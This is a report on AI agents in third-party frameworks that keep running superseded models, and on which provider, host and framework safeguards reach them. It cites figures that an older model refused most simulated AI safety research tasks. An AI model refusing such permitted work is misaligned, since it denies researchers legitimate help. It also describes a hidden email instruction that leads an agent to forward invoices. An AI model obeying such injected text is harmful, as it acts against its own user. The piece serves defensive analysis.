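# Older AI models in third-party agent frameworks after newer safeguards ship

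## What does it mean for an agent to run an older model?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, files and accounts on someone's behalf. It might sort a mailbox, repair code or look up an order. The model produces text, and separate software called an agent framework, or harness, turns some of that text into actions. The model and the framework often come from different organisations. A third-party framework is one made by anyone other than the model's developer.

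An agent runs an older model, or superseded model, when its framework keeps calling a version that is still available after its developer has released a successor. This matters for safety because developers train some of their protections against misuse and attack into each new version. Agents built on the previous version may keep using it for months after the developer releases a more resistant one.

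### How an agent acts

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract between the application and the model. The application lists the available operations, and the model returns a structured request for one of them. The application's code, not the model, then performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation.

Anthropic gives a small example in the documentation for its own agent software. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The framework puts together a request containing its standing instructions, the user's sentence, a description of each tool and the name of a model, and sends it to the service that runs that model. The reply is a tool call to run the test command. The framework runs the command, which shows three failures, and sends a new request containing the whole exchange so far and that output. The next replies are tool calls to read two files,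 then to make an edit and run the tests again. All the tests pass. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, and the user sees the result.

Anthropic runs web search and some other tools on its own servers, but it says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that developers define and run themselves. OpenAI describes the same cycle in five steps. In its sample code, the model's name is a single field in each request, next to the messages and the list of tools, so in principle a developer can change the model by changing one string.

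The same loop exposes agents to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward every invoice in the mailbox to an outside address. The framework puts the message's text into its next request, so the model receives the user's words and the attacker's words in the same input. If the model replies with a call to the send-mail tool and the framework doesn't block it, the framework sends the invoices from the user's own account.

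Security writers call this indirect injection, as opposed to direct injection, in which a malicious user types the instructions. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted Anthropic's description of the indirect kind as "third-party threats that hijack the user's original intent". The model's training influences whether its reply includes the send-mail call, and the framework determines whether that call runs at once or waits for a person to approve it.

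### Separate parts, separate versions

FitzGerald's main point in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (2026) is that the model can be separate from the rest of the agent. OpenClaw, an open-source framework, keeps the user's memory, preferences and connections to mail and calendar on the user's device, and the user can change the model with a one-line command. The model is also a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists the kinds of names the setting accepts.

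The framework and the model therefore have separate version numbers, and either can be updated without changing the other. A deployer can install every weekly release of a framework and still call a model from the previous winter, or use an outdated copy of the framework with the newest model, as long as the two are compatible.

Running such an agent involves several parties. The provider develops a model and offers it through its own application programming interface (API). A host is a cloud or routing service, such as Amazon Bedrock, that serves models made by others. The deployer is the person or organisation that configures and runs a particular agent. If a dental practice runs an open-source framework that calls a Claude model through Bedrock, Anthropic is the provider, Amazon is the host and the practice is the deployer. The framework's maintainers may have no contract with any of them.

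### Snapshots, aliases and end dates

A snapshot is a fixed model version that a program can call by its own identifier, such as OpenAI's `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`. The shorter name `gpt-5.5` is an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot over time. Pinning means configuring an application to use a snapshot rather than an alias.

Aliases differ in the range of models they can point to. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved `chat-latest`, which follows the model in ChatGPT, to a new snapshot in June, August and October 2026. Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-5` has a much narrower range. It points to the most recent dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and can never deliver Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. In its 2025 *Models overview*, Anthropic promised to repoint aliases "typically within a week" of a new snapshot.

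From the 4.6 generation on, Claude model identifiers have no date, but each still refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic calls the belief that they are aliases "a common misconception" and ships every updated version under a new identifier. Anyone who wrote `claude-opus-4-6` into a configuration file in February 2026 therefore pinned the model, whether they meant to or not.

Deprecation is a provider's announcement that it will withdraw a model on a later date. Retirement, or shutdown, is the date the provider stops serving the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days between the two for publicly released models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI also reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance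 requires it. Both companies label models "legacy" when they will get no further updates and may be deprecated.

The release of a successor does not by itself retire the older model. An agent pinned to that model keeps working through the notice period but breaks at retirement. On the Claude API, a request to a retired model returns a "not found" error. The provider does not automatically redirect the request to the successor, so somebody has to edit the configuration.

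It can be unclear which model names a shutdown date applies to. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer with `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` in production asked whether the shutdown notice covered only that snapshot or also the alias `gpt-5-mini`. Anthropic's notice for Opus 4.5 explicitly includes the name without a date.

A model's retirement date may not apply everywhere. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service on Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a model is shut down. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run them without the developer's service, so a retirement date doesn't stop people from running copies they already have.

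### Measuring the delay

Deployment lag is the time between a safeguard's release and the day a given deployment runs under it. As a formula,

$$L = t_{\text{adopt}} - t_{\text{ship}}$$

where $t_{\text{ship}}$ is the date the safeguard shipped and $t_{\text{adopt}}$ the date the deployment began to run with it. When the safeguard is part of a new model's training, adoption means calling that model or a later one that keeps the safeguard.

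Different people control different stretches of this time, so it helps to split it. The host delay runs until the deployer's host offers the new model. The framework delay is any further wait until the framework supports it. The switching delay is the rest, from the day the deployer could have changed models to the day they did. With $t_{\text{host}}$ and $t_{\text{fw}}$ for the dates on which host and framework are ready,

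$$L = (t_{\text{host}} - t_{\text{ship}}) + (t_{\text{ready}} - t_{\text{host}}) + (t_{\text{adopt}} - t_{\text{ready}})$$

where $t_{\text{ready}}$ is the later of $t_{\text{host}}$ and $t_{\text{fw}}$. That condition prevents double counting. If the maintainers add support for a model before the host lists it, the framework delay is zero.

A new model can reach cloud hosts without delay. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.7 on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry on the day of its release. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on Bedrock on 1 June 2026, 39 days after the date in the snapshot's name. That gap is probably longer than usual, because the same announcement introduced OpenAI's models on a new Bedrock endpoint and included the older GPT-5.4.

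Agent frameworks can take longer to support a new model when it requires a different kind of request. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, accepts tool calls only through the company's Responses API. A framework that sends tool calls through the older Chat Completions interface needs new code before it can use Astra as an agent.

A smaller incompatibility can have the same effect. Many programs set a "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude 4.7 and later models. If a framework always sends its own value, a deployer who changes only the model's name from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 will find that the agent fails with an error. The deployer may then have to wait for the maintainers to fix the framework, or patch it themselves.

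Once the host and framework are ready, only the switching delay remains, and it can last until the older model is retired. Some of that time goes to useful work. For example, Anthropic advised customers to re-tune their prompts and harnesses for Opus 4.7 because it follows instructions more literally than its predecessors.

### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives the model's release date as 5 February 2026 and lists its retirement as "not sooner than February 5, 2027". Its successor, Opus 4.7, was released on 16 April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported the release the same day. Google Cloud dates its own listing of Opus 4.7 to 15 April.

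A deployer who adopted Opus 4.6 at launch and changes nothing until the earliest possible retirement date, 5 February 2027, runs the newest Opus model for only 70 days. From 16 April 2026, the deployer runs a superseded model for the remaining 295 days, about four fifths of the year.

How those 295 days divide depends on the deployment. The host delay was zero on the clouds that Anthropic named at launch. If the framework sent a fixed temperature and its maintainers took two weeks to remove it, 14 days would count as framework delay and the other 281 as deployer delay.

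The figure is a minimum wait for the model's removal, because "not sooner than" gives only the earliest possible retirement date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, that date was 15 October 2026, but in early December Anthropic still listed it as active and had announced no deprecation. Opus 4.6 had no deprecation notice at that point either. With 60 days' notice, Anthropic would have to announce the withdrawal of Opus 4.6 by 7 December 2026 to retire it on the earliest date. Google Cloud gives the same earliest date, 5 February 2027, for its own service.

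The lag also differs by safeguard, because it is counted from the release that introduced each one. By December 2026 Anthropic had followed Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 appeared exactly a year before its own retirement floor, as Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did, it came out on 22 September 2026. In that case, an agent that stays on Opus 4.6 until 5 February 2027 will have gone 295 days without whatever protection Opus 4.7 introduced, and 136 days without anything new in Opus 5.5.

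The agent may miss only modest safety changes in that time. Anthropic described Opus 4.7's overall safety profile as similar to that of Opus 4.6, with better resistance to prompt injection but modestly weaker results on one measure, overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances. The length of a lag therefore doesn't show how much safety changed between models, or whether it improved.

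### Outdated software and unannounced changes

Running an older model is a different problem from running outdated framework software and needs a different fix, though people easily confuse the two because both leave an agent behind the current release. If a framework bug lets a command escape its sandbox, the walled-off area in which the agent is supposed to work, only a software update removes the bug, even if the agent switches to a newer model. Installing the latest framework release does not improve a model's trained resistance to injected instructions unless the release also changes which model the agent calls.

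A model can seem to change even when nobody has touched the configuration. When Opus 4.7 came out, Axios reported that users had complained for weeks that Opus 4.6 "had quietly gotten worse", but such complaints do not establish that the model changed. Anthropic says that it never updates the weights (the numbers set by training) or configuration behind an existing model identifier. It acknowledges that the systems around the model, including the request router, sampling logic and safety classifiers, can change, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

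A deployer who pins a snapshot fixes the model's weights but leaves everything else under the provider's control. This can cause performance problems, but it can also help safety, because a provider that improves its classifiers may protect an agent on an old snapshot without any action by the deployer.

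## Which new safeguards reach models already in use?

An agent running on an old model snapshot gets only some of its provider's later safeguards, depending on where each one is implemented. A model-level safeguard is safe behaviour trained into the weights of one version. A service-level safeguard is a filter, classifier or account check that the provider or host runs around the model. A framework-level safeguard is a limit in the agent software, such as a sandbox or a prompt for the user to approve an action. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* similarly treats model training and real-time enforcement as separate layers of the company's work.

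Service-level safeguards are the only kind a provider can add to an old snapshot without the deployer's help, but Anthropic has often applied new classifiers only to its newer models.

### Trained behaviour

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company trained the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, partly through reinforcement learning. In this method, people or other AI models judge responses, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred responses more likely. Since Anthropic never changes the weights behind an existing identifier, an agent pinned to Opus 4.6 gets none of the company's training for later models.

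An agent still running Opus 4.6 lacks the changes Anthropic made in Opus 4.7. The newer model resists prompt injection better. It also refused only 33% of simulated AI safety research tasks, down from 88% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, so some of the new training made the model less restrictive. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reported that Anthropic also experimented during training with ways to limit the model's cyber capabilities specifically.

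When deployers call an alias instead of a fixed version, the provider can change the version for them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months. It also cites Google's statement that its auto-updated Gemini aliases always point to the latest stable model. An agent that calls one of these names gets newly trained safeguards without anyone editing its configuration, along with everything else that changed in the new model.

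### Classifiers and account checks

The classifiers that providers use as safeguards are separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They run on the provider's side, so the provider can change them for all its customers at once, including those who use third-party tools. According to documentation for the code editor Cursor, reproduced by Tech Dev Notes (2026), any blocks users encounter come from Anthropic's API, not from Cursor.

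Anthropic updates classifiers on models already in use. On 6 August 2026, it updated the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Deployers using Anthropic's own API did not have to install anything. But this update revised a classifier that Fable 5 already had, and Anthropic has often not added new kinds of classifier to its older models.

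Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), its baseline set of protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, these included training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic then released Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3, which it implements partly with real-time classifiers. It released the smaller Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

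Sonnet 4.5, the next Sonnet model after Sonnet 4, did come with CBRN classifiers, which sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advises affected customers to send those requests to Sonnet 4, because it "uses different safety measures". Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* offers app users the same option. This advice would make little sense if Sonnet 4 ran the same classifiers.

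Anthropic also varied its safeguards by model version in 2026. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes classifiers that stop a model from helping with certain work on frontier language models. These classifiers apply to Opus 5.5 but not to Opus 5. Opus 5.5 also has biology classifiers similar to those on Fable 5, while the biology safeguards on Opus 5 resemble those on the older Opus 4.8.

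To hinder distillation, the practice of training another model on Claude's outputs, Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text that an agent's model produces between tool calls. This makes the text less useful for training. In mid-2026 the company did this only for Fable 5, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's own risk assessment.

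The coverage of the cyber classifiers is less clear. Help Net Security reported that Opus 4.7 shipped with automatic blocks on prohibited and high-risk cyber requests. Anthropic relaxes these blocks for security professionals after checking their identity and work. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, this exemption covered Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 before October 2026. Opus 4.6 may be missing from that list because it had no such blocks. However, in July 2026 Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described the blocks as applying to Opus and Sonnet models, without giving version numbers.

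The exemption programme is another account check that changed for new models but not for existing access. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three levels of access, each with its own security requirements, for models from Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 onwards. Anthropic said organisations already in the programme could keep using their existing models under their existing terms.

Anthropic treats versions differently because it matches safeguards to each model's capability. For Fable 5, it set its cyber classifiers to block more harmless requests than on previous models so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. By this reasoning, an older model without a given classifier isn't necessarily a gap in protection, because it would be less help to someone writing malware.

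That argument is much weaker for prompt injection. An attacker who wants an agent to forward invoices needs only a model that can send email. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories of requests its classifiers decline: cyber harm, biological harm, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, and a general category for other harms. None is specifically for prompt injection, so a deployer can't rely on these classifiers to make up for an older model's weaker training against it.

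Classifiers on a new model can send requests back to an older one. When they flag a cyber request to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, Anthropic's apps automatically rerun it on Opus 4.8. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. If they use the version that runs on Anthropic's servers, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the older model for about an hour. During that time, an agent configured for the newest model has only the older model's trained resistance to attack.

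Abraham and Bucknall provide only indirect evidence about GPT and Gemini models. They found that OpenAI's and Google's usage policies apply to each company's whole service, with no separate policy for particular versions. These policies list forbidden uses but don't identify the classifiers that run on a given snapshot, so the study doesn't establish whether older GPT and Gemini models have the same classifiers as new ones.

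### The same model through a cloud host

Anthropic's classifiers can also affect agents that call Claude through a cloud host. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that, from Claude 4 onwards, classifiers can stop a response while the model is producing it. Anthropic lists this feature for all models on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, as well as on its own API. AWS's *Anthropic* explains how Amazon bills such refusals on one Bedrock endpoint. These documents show that the hosts can relay a refusal, but not that every classifier runs on every model version.

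Safeguard updates can reach third-party cloud platforms later than the developer's own services. When Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it started with its own services and listed Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Foundry as "to follow". Two agents using the same model could therefore run under different classifiers for a time.

The services around the classifiers differ too:

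- **Exemptions.** In July 2026 Anthropic didn't offer its cyber exemption on Bedrock or Vertex AI. By October it had opened the programme to Google Cloud customers but still restricted it on Bedrock, which did not yet support human review of automated safety flags.
- **Fallback.** In June 2026 the automatic retry on Anthropic's servers did not work on Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. By late November the company had extended it to one of its Google Cloud services.

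A host can also add its own filters. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filtering to GPT-5 models by default, and that OpenAI's own API doesn't include this filtering. A deployer who moves an agent from Azure to OpenAI's API would lose that filter without changing the model.

### Limits in the framework

A framework applies its limits after the model has replied, so they work with any model. If the maintainers of a mail agent add an approval prompt before each outgoing message, a deployer who installs the update and leaves the setting on gets that protection even with a two-year-old model. The model's provider can't install the update or change the setting remotely.

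Frameworks also need updates to work with a provider's new classifiers. In May 2025, the code editor Zed (2025) added support for the refusal signal that Anthropic had introduced with Claude 4. Anthropic sends a refusal as a normal, successful response, sometimes with no content, and warns that monitoring based on error rates will miss it. A framework that ends its loop whenever a reply contains no tool call could treat a refusal as a finished task.

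Some framework options also depend on the host. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) framework for testing AI models, can retry refused requests on another Claude model. According to AISI's *Fallbacks*, this option works only with Anthropic's own API, and on Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure, Inspect ignores it and shows a warning.

### Why developers can't patch open weights remotely

Requests to a downloaded copy of an open-weight model go to the operator's machine, not the developer's servers, so the developer can't screen them with a classifier and has no account to check. It also can't replace the files, so a safer version reaches only the operators who download and install it. Operators can also modify the weights, so their copies may not keep the original safety training.

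Each host of an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, decides how to run the model's files and when to replace them. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI serves gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose the format it uses.

A host can bring newer safeguards to its own customers by moving them to newer models. Groq, for instance, automatically redirects requests for some older models in Llama, Meta's open-weight family, to newer ones. People who run private copies have to manage this themselves. *The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference* (Skelton, 2026), published by the hosting company DigitalOcean, describes this as a trade in which they get full control over which version they run but take on the work of maintaining it.

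| Safeguard | Who controls it | Does it reach older versions? |
|---|---|---|
| Training against prompt injection in Opus 4.7 | Anthropic trains the model; the deployer chooses the version | No |
| CBRN classifiers introduced with Opus 4 | Anthropic | Apparently not Sonnet 4, released at the same time; Sonnet 4.5 has them |
| Automatic cyber blocks | Anthropic | Documented for Opus 4.7; unclear for earlier models |
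| Classifiers for frontier language model development | Anthropic | On Opus 5.5 and the Fable models, but not Opus 5 |
| August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier | Anthropic, with later arrival on cloud hosts | Yes, it reached a model already in use |
| October 2026 account requirements for cyber access | Anthropic | No, existing access kept its old terms |
| Azure's default content filter | Microsoft | Covers GPT-5 models on Azure; coverage of earlier versions not established |
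| Sandboxes and approval prompts | Framework maintainers and the deployer | Yes, after a framework update and with the setting on |
| Safer release of an open-weight model | Whoever runs the copy | Only if the operator installs it |

### Can a deployer tell which safeguards apply?

*Silent Updates* (August 2026) measured how much outsiders can learn about changes to models after release. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations, and seven hosts on four further questions. They gave credit only for what an outsider could find in public documents, terms of service or ordinary API responses. One rater did all the scoring. A co-author then audited the evidence behind the scores but did not score the providers independently, so the study can't show how closely two raters would agree.

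All nine providers expose versioned identifiers. Five of them document snapshots that a deployer can pin, and two publish which snapshot each alias currently points to. Only two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, at 23, and Meta lowest, at 8.

Seven of the nine companies publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. OpenAI's GPT-5 report, for example, gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` but doesn't match them to dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Anthropic comes closest because it names the fixed snapshot it tested, but customers still have to trust that the weights and classifiers behind that name match the tested system.

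Better verification is possible. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code calculated from the files, so an evaluator can later check that they haven't changed. The low scores elsewhere reflect a lack of public evidence and don't show that any provider serves the wrong model.

Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a safety classifier as a silent update, even when the model's weights stay the same. Such a change leaves the deployer with outdated information about the agent's safeguards, even if it makes the agent safer.

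A classifier that people assume is running can also be switched off. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in an August 2026 risk report.

The CBRN classifiers should apply to an agent running on Opus 4.6, because Anthropic released the model under ASL-3. It is unclear whether the cyber blocks also apply. Anthropic's list of models with classifiers that can decline a request omits Opus 4.6, but it also omits Opus 4.8, which the company describes elsewhere as having "its own safety systems". Omission from the list therefore doesn't prove that no classifier runs.

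Testing the agent with ordinary requests won't show the deployer whether a classifier is running. The API sends a signal when a classifier blocks something, but a request that a classifier approved looks the same as one that no classifier checked.

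## How does an open framework choose and update its model?

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, saves the name of a model during setup and normally keeps using that model until someone changes the setting. The project has added support for some new models within days of their release. This makes the new models available to existing users but doesn't switch them over.

### Where OpenClaw stores the model

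OpenClaw keeps its settings in a configuration file. According to OpenClaw's *Models CLI*, the main model setting is `agents.defaults.model.primary`. Its value names a provider and a model, as in `openai/gpt-5.5`.

Most users don't have to edit this file by hand. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reported that guided setup scans the computer for existing AI accounts, API keys and local models. It then sends a test request to the chosen model and saves the choice only if the model responds. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) describes the same check. A superseded model also passes this test if its host still serves it.

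In October 2026, a new user who connected an OpenAI account and had no primary model configured got GPT-6 Astra. Someone who signed in again on an installation already set to GPT-5.5 kept GPT-5.5.

Users who copy the project's sample settings may start on an older model. On 7 September 2026, the sample in OpenClaw's *Configuration* still named Claude Opus 4.6 as the primary model, 144 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.7. The sample also defined `opus` as a nickname for Opus 4.6. Because this nickname exists only in the user's file, unlike a provider's alias, someone who copied it and later typed `/model opus` would get Opus 4.6 even after Anthropic released newer Opus models. The sample settings illustrate the format and are not defaults, and it is unclear how many people copy them.

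### What changes when a user switches

A user can switch models with `openclaw models set` on the command line or `/model` in a chat. The chat command changes the model only for the current conversation unless the user adds an option or has configured a wider scope. The `-a` option also changes the current agent's default, and `-g` changes the default that all agents share. Only an owner or administrator can make these wider changes.

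Even the shared default doesn't control everything. Suppose the dental practice from the earlier example runs several OpenClaw agents on Opus 4.6, and its owner uses `-g` to switch to Opus 5.5. Opus 4.6 could remain in use in three places:

- a conversation in which someone had selected Opus 4.6 by hand
- an agent with its own model setting
- a scheduled job with its own model setting

After the shared default changes, conversations and jobs that inherit it use the new model on their next run. A conversation whose model the user selected by hand keeps the old model, even after the user clears the conversation with `/new` or `/reset`. OpenClaw's status display can show the mismatch, and `/model default` removes the old selection.

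This design protects deliberate choices, such as a model that someone picked for one difficult task. But the main setting alone doesn't show which models a deployment uses, so an owner who wants to retire Opus 4.6 also has to check individual agents, conversations and jobs.

### Fallback and helper models

OpenClaw can also switch models on its own when the primary model fails. It first tries any other saved credentials for the same provider, then any fallback models the deployer has listed, in order. While using a fallback, it periodically tests the original model and switches back once that model recovers. It notifies the user of each change.

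An old fallback can therefore bring back a model the deployer thought they had replaced. If the dental practice makes Opus 5.5 its primary model but leaves Opus 4.6 on the fallback list, an outage can switch the agent back to Opus 4.6 with the same mailbox permissions.

OpenClaw treats a model that a user selected for one conversation more strictly. If that model becomes unreachable, OpenClaw doesn't try the fallbacks, and the reply fails visibly. This makes a retired model easier to notice, but the agent stops working.

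A separate "utility" model handles short internal tasks, such as writing conversation titles and summarising progress. If the deployer doesn't set one, OpenClaw chooses Claude Haiku 4.5 when the main provider is Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Luna when it is OpenAI. An agent whose primary model is the latest Opus can still send some content to Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The risk is probably lower than for the main model, because the documented tasks produce titles and summaries rather than actions such as sending mail. The deployer can choose another utility model or turn this routing off.

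### Does updating OpenClaw update the model?

OpenClaw release 2026.3.22 changed the default OpenAI model to GPT-5.4, according to MPost's *OpenClaw Upgrades Its AI Arsenal And Closes Security Gaps In Latest Release* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, so the change took about 17 days if the version number matches the release date. The two can differ, as with version 2026.7.1, whose notes are dated 13 July. MPost's report, published on 23 March, described a beta build and said the macOS desktop app was still on the previous stable release, so some users waited longer.

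The new default probably affected only new set-ups. MPost didn't report what happened to existing installations, but OpenClaw (2026) called DeepSeek V4 Flash the "onboarding default" in an April beta release. According to the October documentation, the OpenAI default applies only where no primary model is configured. If that rule already applied in March, a user who had chosen another OpenAI model could install 2026.3.22 and stay on that model indefinitely.

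For later models, the dates mostly show when OpenClaw added support, which can happen well before a model becomes the default. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July 2026, and OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) listed compatibility with it on 13 July. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the notes included support for it by 6 September. Astra was the default for new OpenAI set-ups by 22 October, though the change may have happened much earlier.

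| Model | Start of public availability | Change in OpenClaw | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | Default OpenAI model in release 2026.3.22 | About 17 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Compatibility in notes dated 13 July | 4 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Support listed by 6 September | At most 3 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Default for new OpenAI set-ups by 22 October | At most 49 days |

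The framework delay was therefore short for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. For an existing user who stayed on GPT-5.5 into December, most of the total delay was the switching delay. Three models from one provider are too few to establish a typical delay for the whole framework.

OpenClaw can now also add new models to its menu without a software update. It downloads a fresh model catalogue at startup, then checks for changes at most once every six hours. The catalogue can't supply new API addresses or request headers. A model that needs different request code, as GPT-6 Astra did for frameworks using OpenAI's older interface, still has to wait for a software release.

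The menu also steers users towards newer models by hiding those marked as deprecated. A deprecated model still appears if it is already in the user's configuration, and anyone can select a hidden model by typing its full name. These rules may help someone choosing a model for the first time, but they don't change an existing choice.

OpenClaw's maintainers have sometimes changed existing model settings to fix compatibility problems. Fred (2026) reported in an unofficial blog post, *OpenClaw v2026.5.6*, that a repair command in version 2026.5.5 could rewrite a valid route to OpenAI's models. This could leave users who reached GPT-5.5 through a ChatGPT subscription on the wrong route or with a broken agent. The next release, on 6 May, undid the mistake.

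Another update made OpenClaw ignore an outdated `gpt-5.4-mini` entry for accounts connected through ChatGPT. According to OpenClaw's changelog, the entry could cause repeated failures when the agent switched to that model. The maintainers can evidently override a saved model when it stops working. Both changes addressed compatibility, and neither moved users to a model with stronger safeguards.

### Does OpenClaw warn about older models?

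OpenClaw's security guidance, *Prompt injection*, warns that for agents with tools or untrusted content, "prompt-injection risk with older/smaller models is often too high". It recommends the latest generation and best tier of model for any bot that can run tools or access files or networks. This advice is based partly on attack tests in which success rates differed between models.

The same page calls model choice the "first and cheapest layer" of protection and tells users to keep approval prompts, sandboxes and limits on tools even with a new model. Sandboxing is off unless the user enables it. For someone who must use a smaller model, the page recommends read-only tools, strong sandboxing and minimal access to files.

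A user can check an installation by running `openclaw security audit`. In June 2026, OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* included the findings `models.legacy`, which flagged old model families, and `models.weak_tier`, which flagged models below the recommended tiers. Both had the severity "warn", below "critical", and OpenClaw offered no automatic fix for either.

A copy of OpenClaw's audit code from April 2026, in a separately maintained version of the project, compared each configured model's name with fixed patterns. It labelled GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and two early GPT-4 snapshots as legacy. It put every Haiku model in the weak tier, along with GPT models below GPT-5 and Claude models below 4.5. A test file from OpenClaw (2026) that month checked that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Haiku 4.5 each triggered a warning.

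Many superseded models would have passed these checks. Opus 4.6 counted as "Claude 4.5 or later", so an agent still using it after Opus 5.5 was released would have triggered no warning. The weak-tier check also covered only GPT and Claude names, so it did not flag Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest attack success rate of the four models that OpenClaw's security page compares.

The code could also wrongly flag a newer model. Its test for "GPT-5 or later" checked whether the model's name contained `gpt-5`, so it would have reported GPT-6 Astra as "Below GPT-5 family". The maintainers may have fixed this before Astra came out.

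The code also didn't check the utility model or the models users had selected in individual conversations, though it did read the primary models, fallbacks and image models in the configuration file. The dental practice could have received a clean result for its model settings while one old conversation was still using GPT-4.

By November, the two warnings had disappeared from OpenClaw's public list, *Security audit checks*. The Chinese edition of the page still included them on 9 July, but a copy of the list from 24 November had only `models.small_params`, a check for small models. OpenClaw says the list is not exhaustive, so the two warnings may still be in the code.

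The remaining check is based on a model's size, not its age. In the April code, it took the size from the model's name and applied to models with up to 300 billion parameters. It reported a critical problem if such a model lacked full sandboxing or could use web tools. The check would therefore miss an old commercial model with no size in its name.

None of these warnings blocks a model. The April code only adds a finding to a report. According to OpenClaw's description of the audit command, its automatic repair option can make changes such as tightening file permissions, but changing the model isn't on the list. Users can also suppress findings they accept, although OpenClaw still shows a notice that suppressions are active.

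An administrator can enforce a model choice with a separate setting, `modelPolicy.allow`, which lists the models people can select with commands such as `/model`. OpenClaw rejects any other selection. A broad entry such as `openai/*` allows new OpenAI models automatically but also allows old ones. A list of exact names can exclude old models, but someone has to add each new model by hand. One sample in the October documentation allows only Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so a deployer who copied it would prevent users from selecting anything newer.

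### Security fixes for the framework itself

The framework has a patch delay of its own, which runs from the release of a security fix to the day a given deployment installs it:

$$P = t_{\text{install}} - t_{\text{fix}}$$

CVE-2026-35619, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw that allowed a client without read permission to obtain OpenClaw's list of models through its web interface. The project fixed it in release 2026.3.24. GitHub (2026) published an advisory on 30 March that rated the flaw moderate. A user who next updated OpenClaw on 30 April would have run software with a publicly described flaw for 31 days, whichever model the agent called.

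That fix came at least one release after 2026.3.22, the version that made GPT-5.4 the default. Someone who installed OpenClaw 2026.3.22 and never updated it could have been running OpenAI's latest model in a framework with a known vulnerability.

GitLab's list of OpenClaw advisories includes other flaws. In one, the Telegram allowlist could match a person's username instead of their permanent numeric ID. Telegram usernames can change hands, so a stranger who acquired an approved name might have been able to give the agent instructions. Another flaw could let someone make OpenClaw run the wrong program, and a third could let them exhaust its memory with oversized media files.

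Release 2026.3.22 also tightened administrator access and protection against forged proxy connections, according to MPost. Users who installed it got those fixes even if their agents kept their old models.

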